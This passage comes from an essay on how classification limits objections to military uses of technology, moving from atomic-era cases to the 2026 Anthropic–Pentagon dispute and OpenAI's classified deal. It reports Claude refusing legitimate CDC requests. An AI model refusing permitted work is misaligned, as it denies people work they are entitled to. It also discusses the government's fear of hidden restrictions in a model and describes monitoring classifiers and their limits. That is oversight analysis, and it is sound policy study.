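Turner, a research scientist who spent two months trying to stop the deal, gives the most detailed inside account of how the protest worked. He thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit but might care about losing ten who were hard to replace, or even just Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. This illustrates Hirschman's argument that the threat of exit strengthens voice. Turner posted a message in a large DeepMind discussion channel, then privately approached the people who had reacted with a heart. Within a day or two, about 250 colleagues had signed a petition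 to Dean. A cleared employee could not organise this way against a classified use of a model, because she could not post about it in such a channel.

He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits, with a review body that would report every year to all AI staff. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred him to senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. Senior managers kept telling him that Google would not sign. Turner left after Google signed the contract. Dean later left too, but no public information connects his departure to the contract.

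In Turner's account, Google had withdrawn from a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. The reviewers could assess the contract because they knew what the customer wanted, which supports the claim that objectors need to know how the technology will be used. Under the classified agreement, Google may never find out, partly because the wording is so broad. A contract that allows any lawful use would leave reviewers with little to examine even on an unclassified network.

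Other employees left after Turner did. A director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts (Collins 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Liguori, who had joined to work on electricity grids, is an Italian citizen living in London (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She could not have obtained a US clearance, so even if she had stayed, she would probably never have seen how the military used her company's models.

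She told the BBC that she is in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues fear reprisals. Google replied that it has safe channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's report. No resignation is known to have changed the contract. The people who left could at least explain why in public, because they objected to the deal itself rather than to something they had seen under it.

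### Objections that officials buried or punished

By the summer of 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, wanted to stop the government from using the bomb on Japan without warning. The bomb was secret, so he could not go to the newspapers. He wrote a petition to President Truman, which he and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed in July. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

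Secrecy limited the petition at every stage. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, opposed circulating it there. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held it until August 1. It then went to the office of the secretary of war, and Truman probably never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the Army classified it, and it stayed secret for more than a decade.

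Secrecy clearly silenced Szilard, but his petition might not have changed what happened to Hiroshima anyway. Senior officials had already considered demonstrating the bomb first, partly because of an earlier report from Chicago scientists, and had rejected the idea.

In the autumn of 1945, Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic research. By then everyone knew about the bomb, and anyone could read the bill. Szilard and many other scientists from the project lobbied against it and testified to Congress, although they still had to keep the bomb's design secret. In 1946 Congress passed a different law that put a civilian commission in charge. The end of the war and many allies outside science helped them. Still, many of the same people who could not get a petition to the president in July were influencing legislation by winter.

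Oppenheimer's case is the most famous example of a clearance used against a dissenter. In 1949 he chaired an Atomic Energy Commission advisory group that recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled it. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, and a three-member board heard the case for nearly four weeks the following spring. The board found him loyal and discreet but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb had disturbed the majority. The commission confirmed the result by four votes to one, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

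The commissioners cited Oppenheimer's past associations with communists and his dealings with security officers. He had admitted lying to them in 1943. The commissioners did not rely on his views about the bomb. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided their decision because the process had been unfair.

The Oppenheimer case is strong evidence that officials who resent someone's advice can use a clearance review to get rid of him. It doesn't show that dissent alone was enough. Isidor Rabi, another member of the advisory group, had opposed the hydrogen bomb in even harsher moral terms, yet he kept his clearance, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman and went on to advise President Eisenhower. Oppenheimer's past gave his enemies material they lacked against Rabi. But few people can be certain that investigators would find nothing damaging in their past, so the hearing could have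 frightened scientists whose clearances were never in danger.

Roy Woodruff kept his clearance, but his objection had no effect for years. In the early 1980s he ran the nuclear weapons design programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was trying to build an X-ray laser, a weapon powered by a nuclear explosion and meant to shoot down missiles. Edward Teller, one of the laboratory's founders, wrote to the White House science adviser in 1983 that the laser was ready for engineering work. Woodruff thought this was badly misleading and drafted a correction. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send it, and stopped him again a year later when Teller made even larger claims to other officials.

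Woodruff resigned his post in 1985 and ended up in a small, windowless office. He filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, and won. The dispute became public in 1987. The laboratory never produced a working weapon. William Broad tells the story in *Teller's War* (1992).

Woodruff's boss blocked him, as a boss at any company might, but secrecy made the block much more effective. The test results that contradicted Teller were classified, so Woodruff could not publish them and outside physicists could not check who was right.

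### Cleared people who won a hearing

Richard Garwin designed the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test device in his early twenties and advised the government on secret weapons for decades. In March 1968 he and Hans Bethe, a leader of the wartime bomb project, published an article in *Scientific American* against the planned American missile defence. Using physics that any competent reader could check, they explained that an attacker could overwhelm the system with cheap decoys or blind its radars by exploding a warhead high in the atmosphere.

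Several other scientists who had advised presidents also spoke against the system. In August 1969 an amendment to stop it failed in the Senate on a tied vote, and in 1972 a treaty with the Soviet Union strictly limited such defences. The scientists deserve only part of the credit, because many suburban residents also objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. But the scientists gave senators a technical reason to distrust the Pentagon's claims.

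Garwin also helped end the American supersonic transport, a government-funded passenger plane. In 1969 he led a White House review that recommended ending federal support for it. The White House kept his report confidential, but in 1970 he testified to Congress against the plane using public information. He warned that it would be as loud on take-off as 50 jumbo jets. Congress cut off the funding in 1971. Two years later President Nixon abolished the science advisory committee on which Garwin served, probably in part because its members had opposed him in public.

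The plane was a civilian project and Garwin's report was confidential, not classified, so we can learn little from the case about what a person can do with military secrets. It does show that a man with high-level clearances could publicly oppose a president and stay in demand as an adviser, and that an administration can respond by asking for less advice.

David Parnas's resignation is the closest of these cases to a modern dispute over AI. In 1985 the office in charge of President Reagan's missile shield appointed Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military systems, to a panel on its computing needs. It paid him $1,000 a day. He resigned within weeks and wrote short essays explaining why nobody could make the software trustworthy. They argued that it would have to work the first time, in a war nobody could rehearse, against an enemy trying to confuse it. Testing could never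 give enough confidence, because nobody would know what the attack would look like.

*American Scientist* published Parnas's essays that autumn. He based his argument on how people write and test large programs, so he needed no secret facts to make it, and critics could answer him in public. The rest of the panel replied publicly in December, arguing that a more decentralised design would make the software feasible. Parnas won a wide hearing and helped to shape the debate, but Congress kept funding the programme.

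Unlike these men, Robert Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, could not make his case without classified facts. In the early 1970s he learned that an accident such as a fire might defeat the safety devices in some older nuclear weapons. He pressed for modern ones, and Sandia formally warned the Atomic Energy Commission in November 1974. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), until June 1990 the military still kept one of the most worrying missiles on bombers that were ready to take off. By then the heads of the weapons laboratories had warned Congress and the press had reported the danger.

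Peurifoy is an important exception because he eventually succeeded with an objection based on secret facts. He was a senior manager, his laboratory backed him, and preventing such accidents was part of his job. It still took him nearly sixteen years, and an accident could have happened at any time before he succeeded.

### Ellsberg on whom a cleared person listens to

Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, thought that access to secrets could weaken dissent even if no one punished it. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), he describes warning Henry Kissinger in late 1968, shortly before Kissinger joined the White House, what to expect from clearances for programmes more restricted than Top Secret. Ellsberg had held such clearances himself.

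At first, he said, Kissinger would be exhilarated. Then he would feel like a fool for having written and talked about these subjects for years without knowing what presidents knew. Within weeks he would start to think everybody else was a fool. When experts without the clearances gave him advice, he would wonder what they would say if they had seen the secret reports, and would stop paying attention. He would also have to hide what he knew from them, so he would end up managing them instead of learning from them.

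An AI company's head of safety could go through something similar. Suppose she reads classified reports on a foreign rival's progress, and an uncleared researcher then asks her to delay a model by four months. She may think he would not ask if he had seen the reports. She could be right, but he has no way to find out. She may also start to dismiss his evidence about the model's faults, even though the reports have no bearing on it. He would still be free to object, but she might no longer listen.

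This is one man's recollection, published more than thirty years after the conversation, and it is not a study of how cleared people behave. Ellsberg himself is a partial counterexample, since he read secret documents for years and came to oppose the war partly because of them. But the four premises concern only what the cleared employee can say, and Ellsberg was worried about a further problem, whether she can still take in what others tell her.

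### What separates the two groups

| Objection | Could outsiders check the main facts? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's petition (1945) | No | Truman probably never saw it |
| Scientists against the May-Johnson bill (1945–46) | Yes | Congress passed a different law |
| Oppenheimer on the hydrogen bomb (1949) | Mostly no | Truman overruled him; he later lost his clearance |
| Garwin and Bethe on missile defence (1968) | Yes | Near-defeat in the Senate, then a treaty |
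| Garwin on the supersonic plane (1970) | Yes | Congress ended the funding |
| Woodruff on the X-ray laser (1983–85) | No | His director blocked him |
| Parnas on missile-shield software (1985) | Yes | Wide debate; the programme continued |
| Peurifoy on nuclear accidents (from 1974) | Mostly no | Success after nearly sixteen years |

The clearest difference between these cases is whether the objector could make the argument from unclassified facts. A clearance did not prevent Garwin or Parnas from speaking, and it probably helped them, because the public knew they had seen classified information and still disagreed. Woodruff had just as much expertise and at least as good an argument, but his evidence was in classified test results, so his director could block it by refusing to send a letter.

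The objectors' jobs mattered too. Garwin worked for IBM, and Bethe and Parnas were university professors, so the government could stop asking for their advice but could not fire them. Woodruff and Peurifoy depended on the laboratories they were criticising. The successful public critics could also take their case elsewhere, usually to a Congress about to vote on money or a bill. An engineer at an AI company is more like Woodruff, because she depends on the organisation she would be criticising. If her model runs under a contract that Congress never votes on separately, she also has less opportunity than Garwin had to take her case to Congress before a vote.

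These cases suggest that the second premise is too strong. People who object to a policy, such as letting AI choose targets, often don't need to know how it is used in a particular case, so classification will not stop them from arguing. Parnas's point about software that nobody can test in realistic conditions would be quite a good argument against many military uses of AI, and a researcher could make it today from published work.

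The premise holds much better for a fault that appears only in classified use. If a model invents fuel figures on an Army network and the public version does it too, a researcher can demonstrate the fault on the public version and argue as Garwin did. If the fault appears only in a version trained for classified work, or only with classified data, she is in Woodruff's position. Such faults will probably become more common as the military's models diverge from the public ones. Cleared safety researchers, such as those OpenAI says it has involved in its Pentagon work, could see these faults, but they would still need someone with authority who is willing to act.

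These cases give less support to the claim that people with a clearance have more to lose by objecting. Only Oppenheimer lost his clearance, and his past gave the government other reasons to revoke it. Woodruff was punished by his employer.

### How much a few famous cases can prove

Eight objections are too few to estimate how often secrecy silences people, and they are not a fair sample. Historians know about them because someone important was involved, a record became public, or the dispute became a scandal. An engineer who noticed a fault in 1975, thought about her clearance and said nothing would have left no record. If there were many like her, the known cases make classified work look more open to dissent than it was.

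The public record can also miss dissent by cleared people. An adviser who privately talks a general out of a bad idea leaves little for historians to find, at least until the papers are declassified. In 1967 Freeman Dyson and three other scientists wrote a secret study for the Pentagon arguing that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would hurt the United States. The study did not become public until 2003. Nobody can say whether it changed anyone's mind, but for 36 years no list of dissent by cleared people could have included it.

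The best-known objectors also had unusual standing. A senator would take a call from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, but might not take one from a 27-year-old engineer on her first classified contract. Most of these objectors worked for or advised the government on its own weapons, whereas an AI company's employees work for a private firm that sells the same technology to the public. Those employees have more unclassified evidence than Woodruff had, but their employer could lose a contract if they object.

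The cases can still support narrower claims. Those of Szilard and Woodruff show that secrecy can keep a serious objection from the people who should hear it, though a clearance doesn't always silence its holder, as the Garwin and Parnas cases show. Whether the facts are public seems to matter a good deal, and for a plausible reason, but other differences between the cases could explain part of the pattern.

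AI companies could produce much better evidence. A company could measure how many safety concerns its cleared and uncleared staff raise per hundred employees each year, how long managers take to answer, and how many concerns lead to a change. It would have to compare people in similar jobs, since an engineer who installs models sees different problems from a researcher who trains them. If the totals were large enough to reveal nothing about a particular contract, the government might well let the company publish them. No AI company appears to have published such figures.

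## Anthropic's question about a military raid and the court ruling that followed

Without such figures, the most detailed recent evidence comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The dispute was mainly about the company's refusal to drop two limits on the use of Claude, but officials also held it against the company that someone there had reportedly asked about Claude's use in a military raid.

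### What the company reportedly asked

In early January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios reported in *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* that the military used Claude during the operation, not just to prepare for it, but could not confirm what Claude did. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's software, but he thought Claude played no meaningful part in the capture.

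The Pentagon's version comes mostly from officials. One of them told Albergotti that Anthropic and Palantir hold regular check-ins, and that at one soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive. The executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, later described his reaction on a podcast. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as asking what would have happened if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight. Michael took this worry to Hegseth. He said the Pentagon's leaders then realised how much they might depend on one supplier, with no alternative.

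Anthropic denied this account. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department. The spokesperson said it had also not discussed this with Palantir or other partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Amodei also told the department, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

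Both sides could be describing the same conversation. If someone at Anthropic asked whether Claude had handled live data properly during the raid, she might have considered it a routine technical question, while a Palantir executive who knew about the contract dispute might have taken it as a complaint. This is a guess, and the court case did not settle it.

The government told the court only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor about an operation. It did not name the raid or Palantir in the papers the judge relied on. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, thought the use immoral or illegal, or had some other concern. The government did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

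At a July 30, 2026 hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Rita Lin asked the government's lawyer, James Harlow, what Anthropic's question about the raid was. He answered that it was not suitable for the public record, according to the live notes in Parloff (2026). Lin asked whether the record ruled out that the executive had only asked whether using Claude in that situation was a good idea. Harlow said it did, and added that no company executive should question how and why the military uses the company's technology. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, did not dispute that an executive had raised a question with a third party, but said there was no evidence that anyone had tried to interfere.

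Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this was a safety question, a moral objection or small talk. They also don't know whether the person who asked it held a clearance.

### From a contract dispute to a supply-chain risk

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued in emails to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and the company feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. These objections were at least partly about safety, but they came from a company instead of an employee.

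The emails stayed polite while the public argument became heated. In January, Amodei published an essay about the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei gave an interview to *The New York Times* in February.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or tamper with the systems they provide. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the limits.

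Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The written justification came afterwards. In a four-page memorandum dated March 2, Michael described a risk that had grown in stages:

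1. Anthropic insisted on terms that limited the military more than the law does.
2. It asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
3. It behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" while negotiations continued.
4. Its leaders questioned the use of Claude "during a time of active military operations".

Michael later said the approval role referred to a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two bans. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any power over operations beyond those bans.

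Michael put the question about the operation last and wrote that it made Anthropic's hostility worse. But Albergotti places it soon after the January raid, before much of the public argument. Michael also wrote that Anthropic's existing terms clearly permitted the use. If so, someone with authority could have settled the matter by telling the executive so, though perhaps only if the executive had the clearance to hear it.

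Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour on August 27, 2026, without a trial. To prove that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, the company had to show three things:

1. The Constitution protected what it had said or done.
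2. The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motive for that response.

The government could still win if it proved that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The government argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because a negotiation can raise matters of great public importance, and Amodei had been discussing how far the government should go in using AI. She treated both his public statements and what he told Hegseth in person as protected speech.

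The government did not dispute that its response would discourage others. Lin also cited a brief in which 38 people who work on AI at major companies warned that the government's actions could chill "open deliberation" and "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse".

The brief is a prediction by people who were speaking out, so it doesn't measure how many others kept quiet. Some open dissent continued. Ma reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, announced on March 7 that she was resigning over surveillance and lethal autonomy. But trade associations, which have little stake in the argument over AI safety, told the court that their members also feared similar treatment.

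The effect on employees may come mostly through their managers. An engineer who wants her company to refuse a military use has to persuade executives who know what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Her managers might agree with her about the danger and still decide they can't afford to refuse.

Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words to judge their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and both he and Trump said it had tried to strong-arm the military. Because the private talks had been courteous, Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure. Michael had listed the company's hostility in the press among his reasons for raising its risk level. Hegseth had also announced the punishment before anyone wrote the formal findings.

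The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the military had accepted the company's limits for two years and had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance during that time. She found no record of concern about a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model even if it signed the contract. Lin reasoned that, if so, signing would not have spared the company punishment.

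The Pentagon's acceptance of the limits for two years is not conclusive, because Michael says its leaders only understood how much they depended on Claude after the raid. That could explain why they suddenly cared more about the limits, but not why Hegseth barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic, which his own lawyers conceded he had no legal power to do.

Lin had other grounds for ruling against the government. Officials had given Anthropic no chance to respond before they acted. The law they used, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns an "adversary" who might covertly sabotage a system, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly and could not access or change a model once the military had installed it. The law also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found no sign that he had.

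The judge came closest to protecting the question itself when she wrote that a technology supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions". But in this part of the ruling she was interpreting a law on military purchasing, not the First Amendment, so it would not necessarily stop the government from punishing a question in some other way.

### The test for people who work for the government

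The government wanted Lin to use a more lenient test from *Pickering v. Board of Education*. An Illinois school board had fired Marvin Pickering, a teacher, for writing a letter to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1968 but recognised that a government employer needs more control over its staff's speech than over the public's. Courts therefore weigh the employee's interest in speaking about a public matter against the government's interest in running its services well. In 1996 the Court extended this approach to contractors in a case about a Kansas trash hauler who had criticised county officials.

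Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply to Anthropic because the government had gone beyond acting as a dissatisfied customer, who can end a contract or choose another supplier. It had barred Anthropic from all federal work, told private companies to shun it and made a public example of it. Lin saw this as an exercise of sovereign power, which a government uses to control the behaviour of people in general. Harlow had conceded that the test does not cover actions that go beyond continuing or ending a contract.

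She applied the test anyway and reached the same result. Limits on the government's use of advanced AI are a matter of public concern, and protecting national security is a legitimate interest. But the measures went much further than that interest required, since they covered agencies with no role in national security. The government's behaviour also undermined its claim that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential, Michael had kept negotiating, and officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

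At the hearing, Lin had asked Harlow whether the government would violate the First Amendment if it ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. He would not answer yes or no, but said the Supreme Court had never recognised mere dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest.

Much of Lin's reasoning depends on how broad the punishment was. If the department had simply let its contract with Anthropic end, the *Pickering* test would probably have applied and the government would have had a much better case. Lin struck down the designation and granted a permanent injunction, but she said the department is free to choose its AI suppliers.

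### The government's strongest case

The government's best argument is that the military would be relying on a model that nobody can fully inspect, from a developer that deliberately trains it to refuse some requests. This argument holds even if nobody at Anthropic is a saboteur. Harlow told Lin that officials can take a rifle apart to check it, but they can't do that with a frontier model. Each new version gives the developer another chance to add a restriction that the military doesn't know about.

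Something similar had already happened by accident. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. The refusals got in the way of legitimate government work. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, but in a battle there might be no time to call the company.

Harlow argued that the question about the raid mattered because, if Anthropic's leaders disapproved of the operation, they might build that moral judgment into a future model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly complained that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief for the government in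 a related case.

This is a good reason for the military to test models thoroughly and to buy from several suppliers, which Michael said he wanted to do. It might also justify dropping a supplier that officials no longer trust. It is a much weaker reason to single out Anthropic as a saboteur, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some things. The department already tests each Claude model before using it, and the government gave Lin no evidence that those tests were inadequate. The argument also doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the Army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

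### The D.C. Circuit disagrees

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, section 4713 of Title 41. Companies must challenge such designations in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, 2026, three of its judges refused to pause the designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of vital AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran.

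At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, with Henderson dissenting.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision. He cited Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and noted that these had stopped the model from doing government tasks more than once. He also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. That dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

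If Katsas meant the conversation with Palantir, the two courts understood it very differently. Katsas described a dispute over contract terms, while Lin could not tell what the executive had asked and noted that Amodei had already assured the department he had no objection.

| | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
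| Why the government acted | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Required before the government acted | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement, since Anthropic is easier to call "any person" than "an adversary", but it does not explain why the courts reached such different conclusions about the government's motive. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had argued in March that refusing to sign a contract can be principled, even noble, without being speech, which supports the appeals court. But it accepted that Anthropic might have a free-speech claim if the government were demanding custom-made expression, since a language model is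 in a sense built out of expression.

The outcomes of both cases could still change. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. In the California case, the government was expected to appeal, Axios reported in August in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

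For now, Anthropic has won against one designation but remains subject to the other, so its victory in California has not restored its place as a military supplier.

### If a cleared employee had asked

Lin's ruling protects a company that publicly criticises the government and explains why it limits its product, but it does not settle what would happen to a cleared employee who asks about a classified operation.

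Suppose an engineer supports her company's model on a Secret network and knows that it often misidentifies people in night-time drone footage. After a raid, she asks her contact at the contractor whether officers used the model to find their target. The contractor tells the Pentagon, which suspends her access. She had a good safety reason to ask, but she asked in private about a single operation. Anthropic's free-speech claim rested on its arguments about limits on AI, so Lin did not have to decide whether the First Amendment protects a question like hers.

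If the engineer sued the government, a court would be more likely than Lin was to use the *Pickering* test, because suspending one person's access is much more like managing a workforce than blacklisting a company is. The government would argue that the need to protect the operation outweighed her interest in asking. It might also cite *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. If a court extended that rule to contractors' staff, she could lose because asking about failures was her job. Under *Egan*, a court probably would not review a decision to revoke her clearance.

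The whistleblower laws may not help either, because they protect people who report evidence of certain problems, and so far she has only asked a question. She would be safer writing to the official who oversees the contract to describe the model's errors at night and ask him to check whether anyone was relying on it for that purpose. He could act on this without telling her anything about the raid.

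Companies might respond to the dispute by telling their staff not to ask about operations. No AI company is known to have done this, and nobody can say whether the department would have punished Anthropic for the question alone. It would be better for employees to send such questions in writing through a cleared manager, so that if an official later objected, a judge could at least find out what the employee had asked.

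## Cleared safety researchers as a safeguard

The best safety argument for clearances is that a safety researcher with a clearance and a job inside a classified system might be able to check what her company's model did in an operation without having to ask a contractor. Without clearances, nobody who helped train a model can see how it behaves in classified use.

Military users know their mission but are seldom familiar with the model. Suppose naval officers use a model to summarise reports on suspicious ships, and it sometimes merges the histories of two ships that share a name. The summaries read well, so the officers have no reason to complain. A researcher who had seen the model confuse people with the same name during testing could recognise the fault from three or four examples. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told Groz that a model's recommendations "can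 sound extremely convincing" when they are badly wrong.

Secrecy would restrict what the researcher could do with her discovery, but she would not have made it without a clearance. If a company chose not to clear its safety staff so that they stayed free to speak, they could discuss the public model but would know very little about the classified one. The company would still have cleared employees around the network, mostly engineers and sales staff whose job is to get the military to use the model more.

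### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

A clearance alone doesn't let a company see anything. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and still knew little about how the military used Claude Gov.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the public version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguard produced risk scores but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. The usage policy bound users only by contract, so if an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop it and probably wouldn't have found out.

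Anthropic had to train a replacement to correct a fault in a model the military had already installed. It did not run or supervise the tests the new model had to pass, and only responded to the department's feedback and requests.

Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from its government customers about Claude's performance. This is mildly reassuring, but the naval officers with the merged ships would also have sent positive feedback. A company that can't see prompts learns of a fault only if a user notices it and someone reports it.

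The Pentagon might well have objected if Anthropic had been able to see and change more. Officials already feared that the company might tamper with Claude, and Anthropic's inability to do so helped it in court. A safety team would want much the same access as a saboteur, so any arrangement that lets a developer check its model in classified use has to convince the military that the developer won't abuse that access.

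### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI says it has such an arrangement. It reached its agreement on February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, and OpenAI published an outline the next day. The company set three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" score for citizens. The contract lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI relies on several protections to keep those purposes within its red lines:

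- The models run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone.
- OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that watch the main model and may block some of its actions.
- Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".
- OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks its terms.

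The contract also refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when the parties signed. OpenAI says the department would still have to meet those standards if Congress or the Pentagon later loosened the rules.

On March 2 the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Sam Altman admitted that the first announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

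OpenAI has not defined "in the loop". In discussions of weapons, a human in the loop is usually someone who must approve an action before the machine takes it. OpenAI seems to mean something looser, since it also wrote that the researchers would "help improve systems over time". That phrase could describe a researcher who reads alerts every morning and can halt a use, or one who joins a monthly call about bugs.

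### The earlier promise at Los Alamos

OpenAI had made a similar promise a year earlier for work on nuclear security. *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that OpenAI would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. Much of the planned work was ordinary science, such as research on diseases and the power grid. For the nuclear work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations with its own security-cleared researchers.

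Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that it moved Venado to a classified network in 2025 and that the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model by late August. That was about six months before the Pentagon deal, although Glover described the deal as OpenAI's first classified work. Kevin Weil of Detachment 201, then still at OpenAI, visited for the launch. The laboratory listed some intended uses, including studying how plutonium ages, but did not describe any reviews or say what OpenAI's cleared researchers had done.

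The Pentagon terms resemble the Los Alamos ones, and it is fairly likely that OpenAI modelled them on those, though it has not said so. But the published Pentagon terms leave out the review of use cases. At Los Alamos, a researcher who took part in such a review could have objected before a project began. The Pentagon terms allow every lawful purpose from the start, so she would probably learn about a worrying use only after it had begun, if at all.

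### Four things a cleared researcher would need

Suppose one of OpenAI's classifiers flags 40 requests in a week from one military unit. The unit is asking the model to sort phone location data that the government bought from a broker, and some of the phones may belong to Americans. A cleared safety researcher has to work out whether this exceeds the limit that OpenAI and the department set in March.

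She would first need to see what the unit is doing. She would have to read the requests themselves, because a count of alerts does not show whose phones are involved. Even the requests may not show whether the unit is breaking the contract. The contract bans "deliberate" tracking of Americans, so she would have to find out why the unit wanted the data, and an officer could tell her that she has no need to know.

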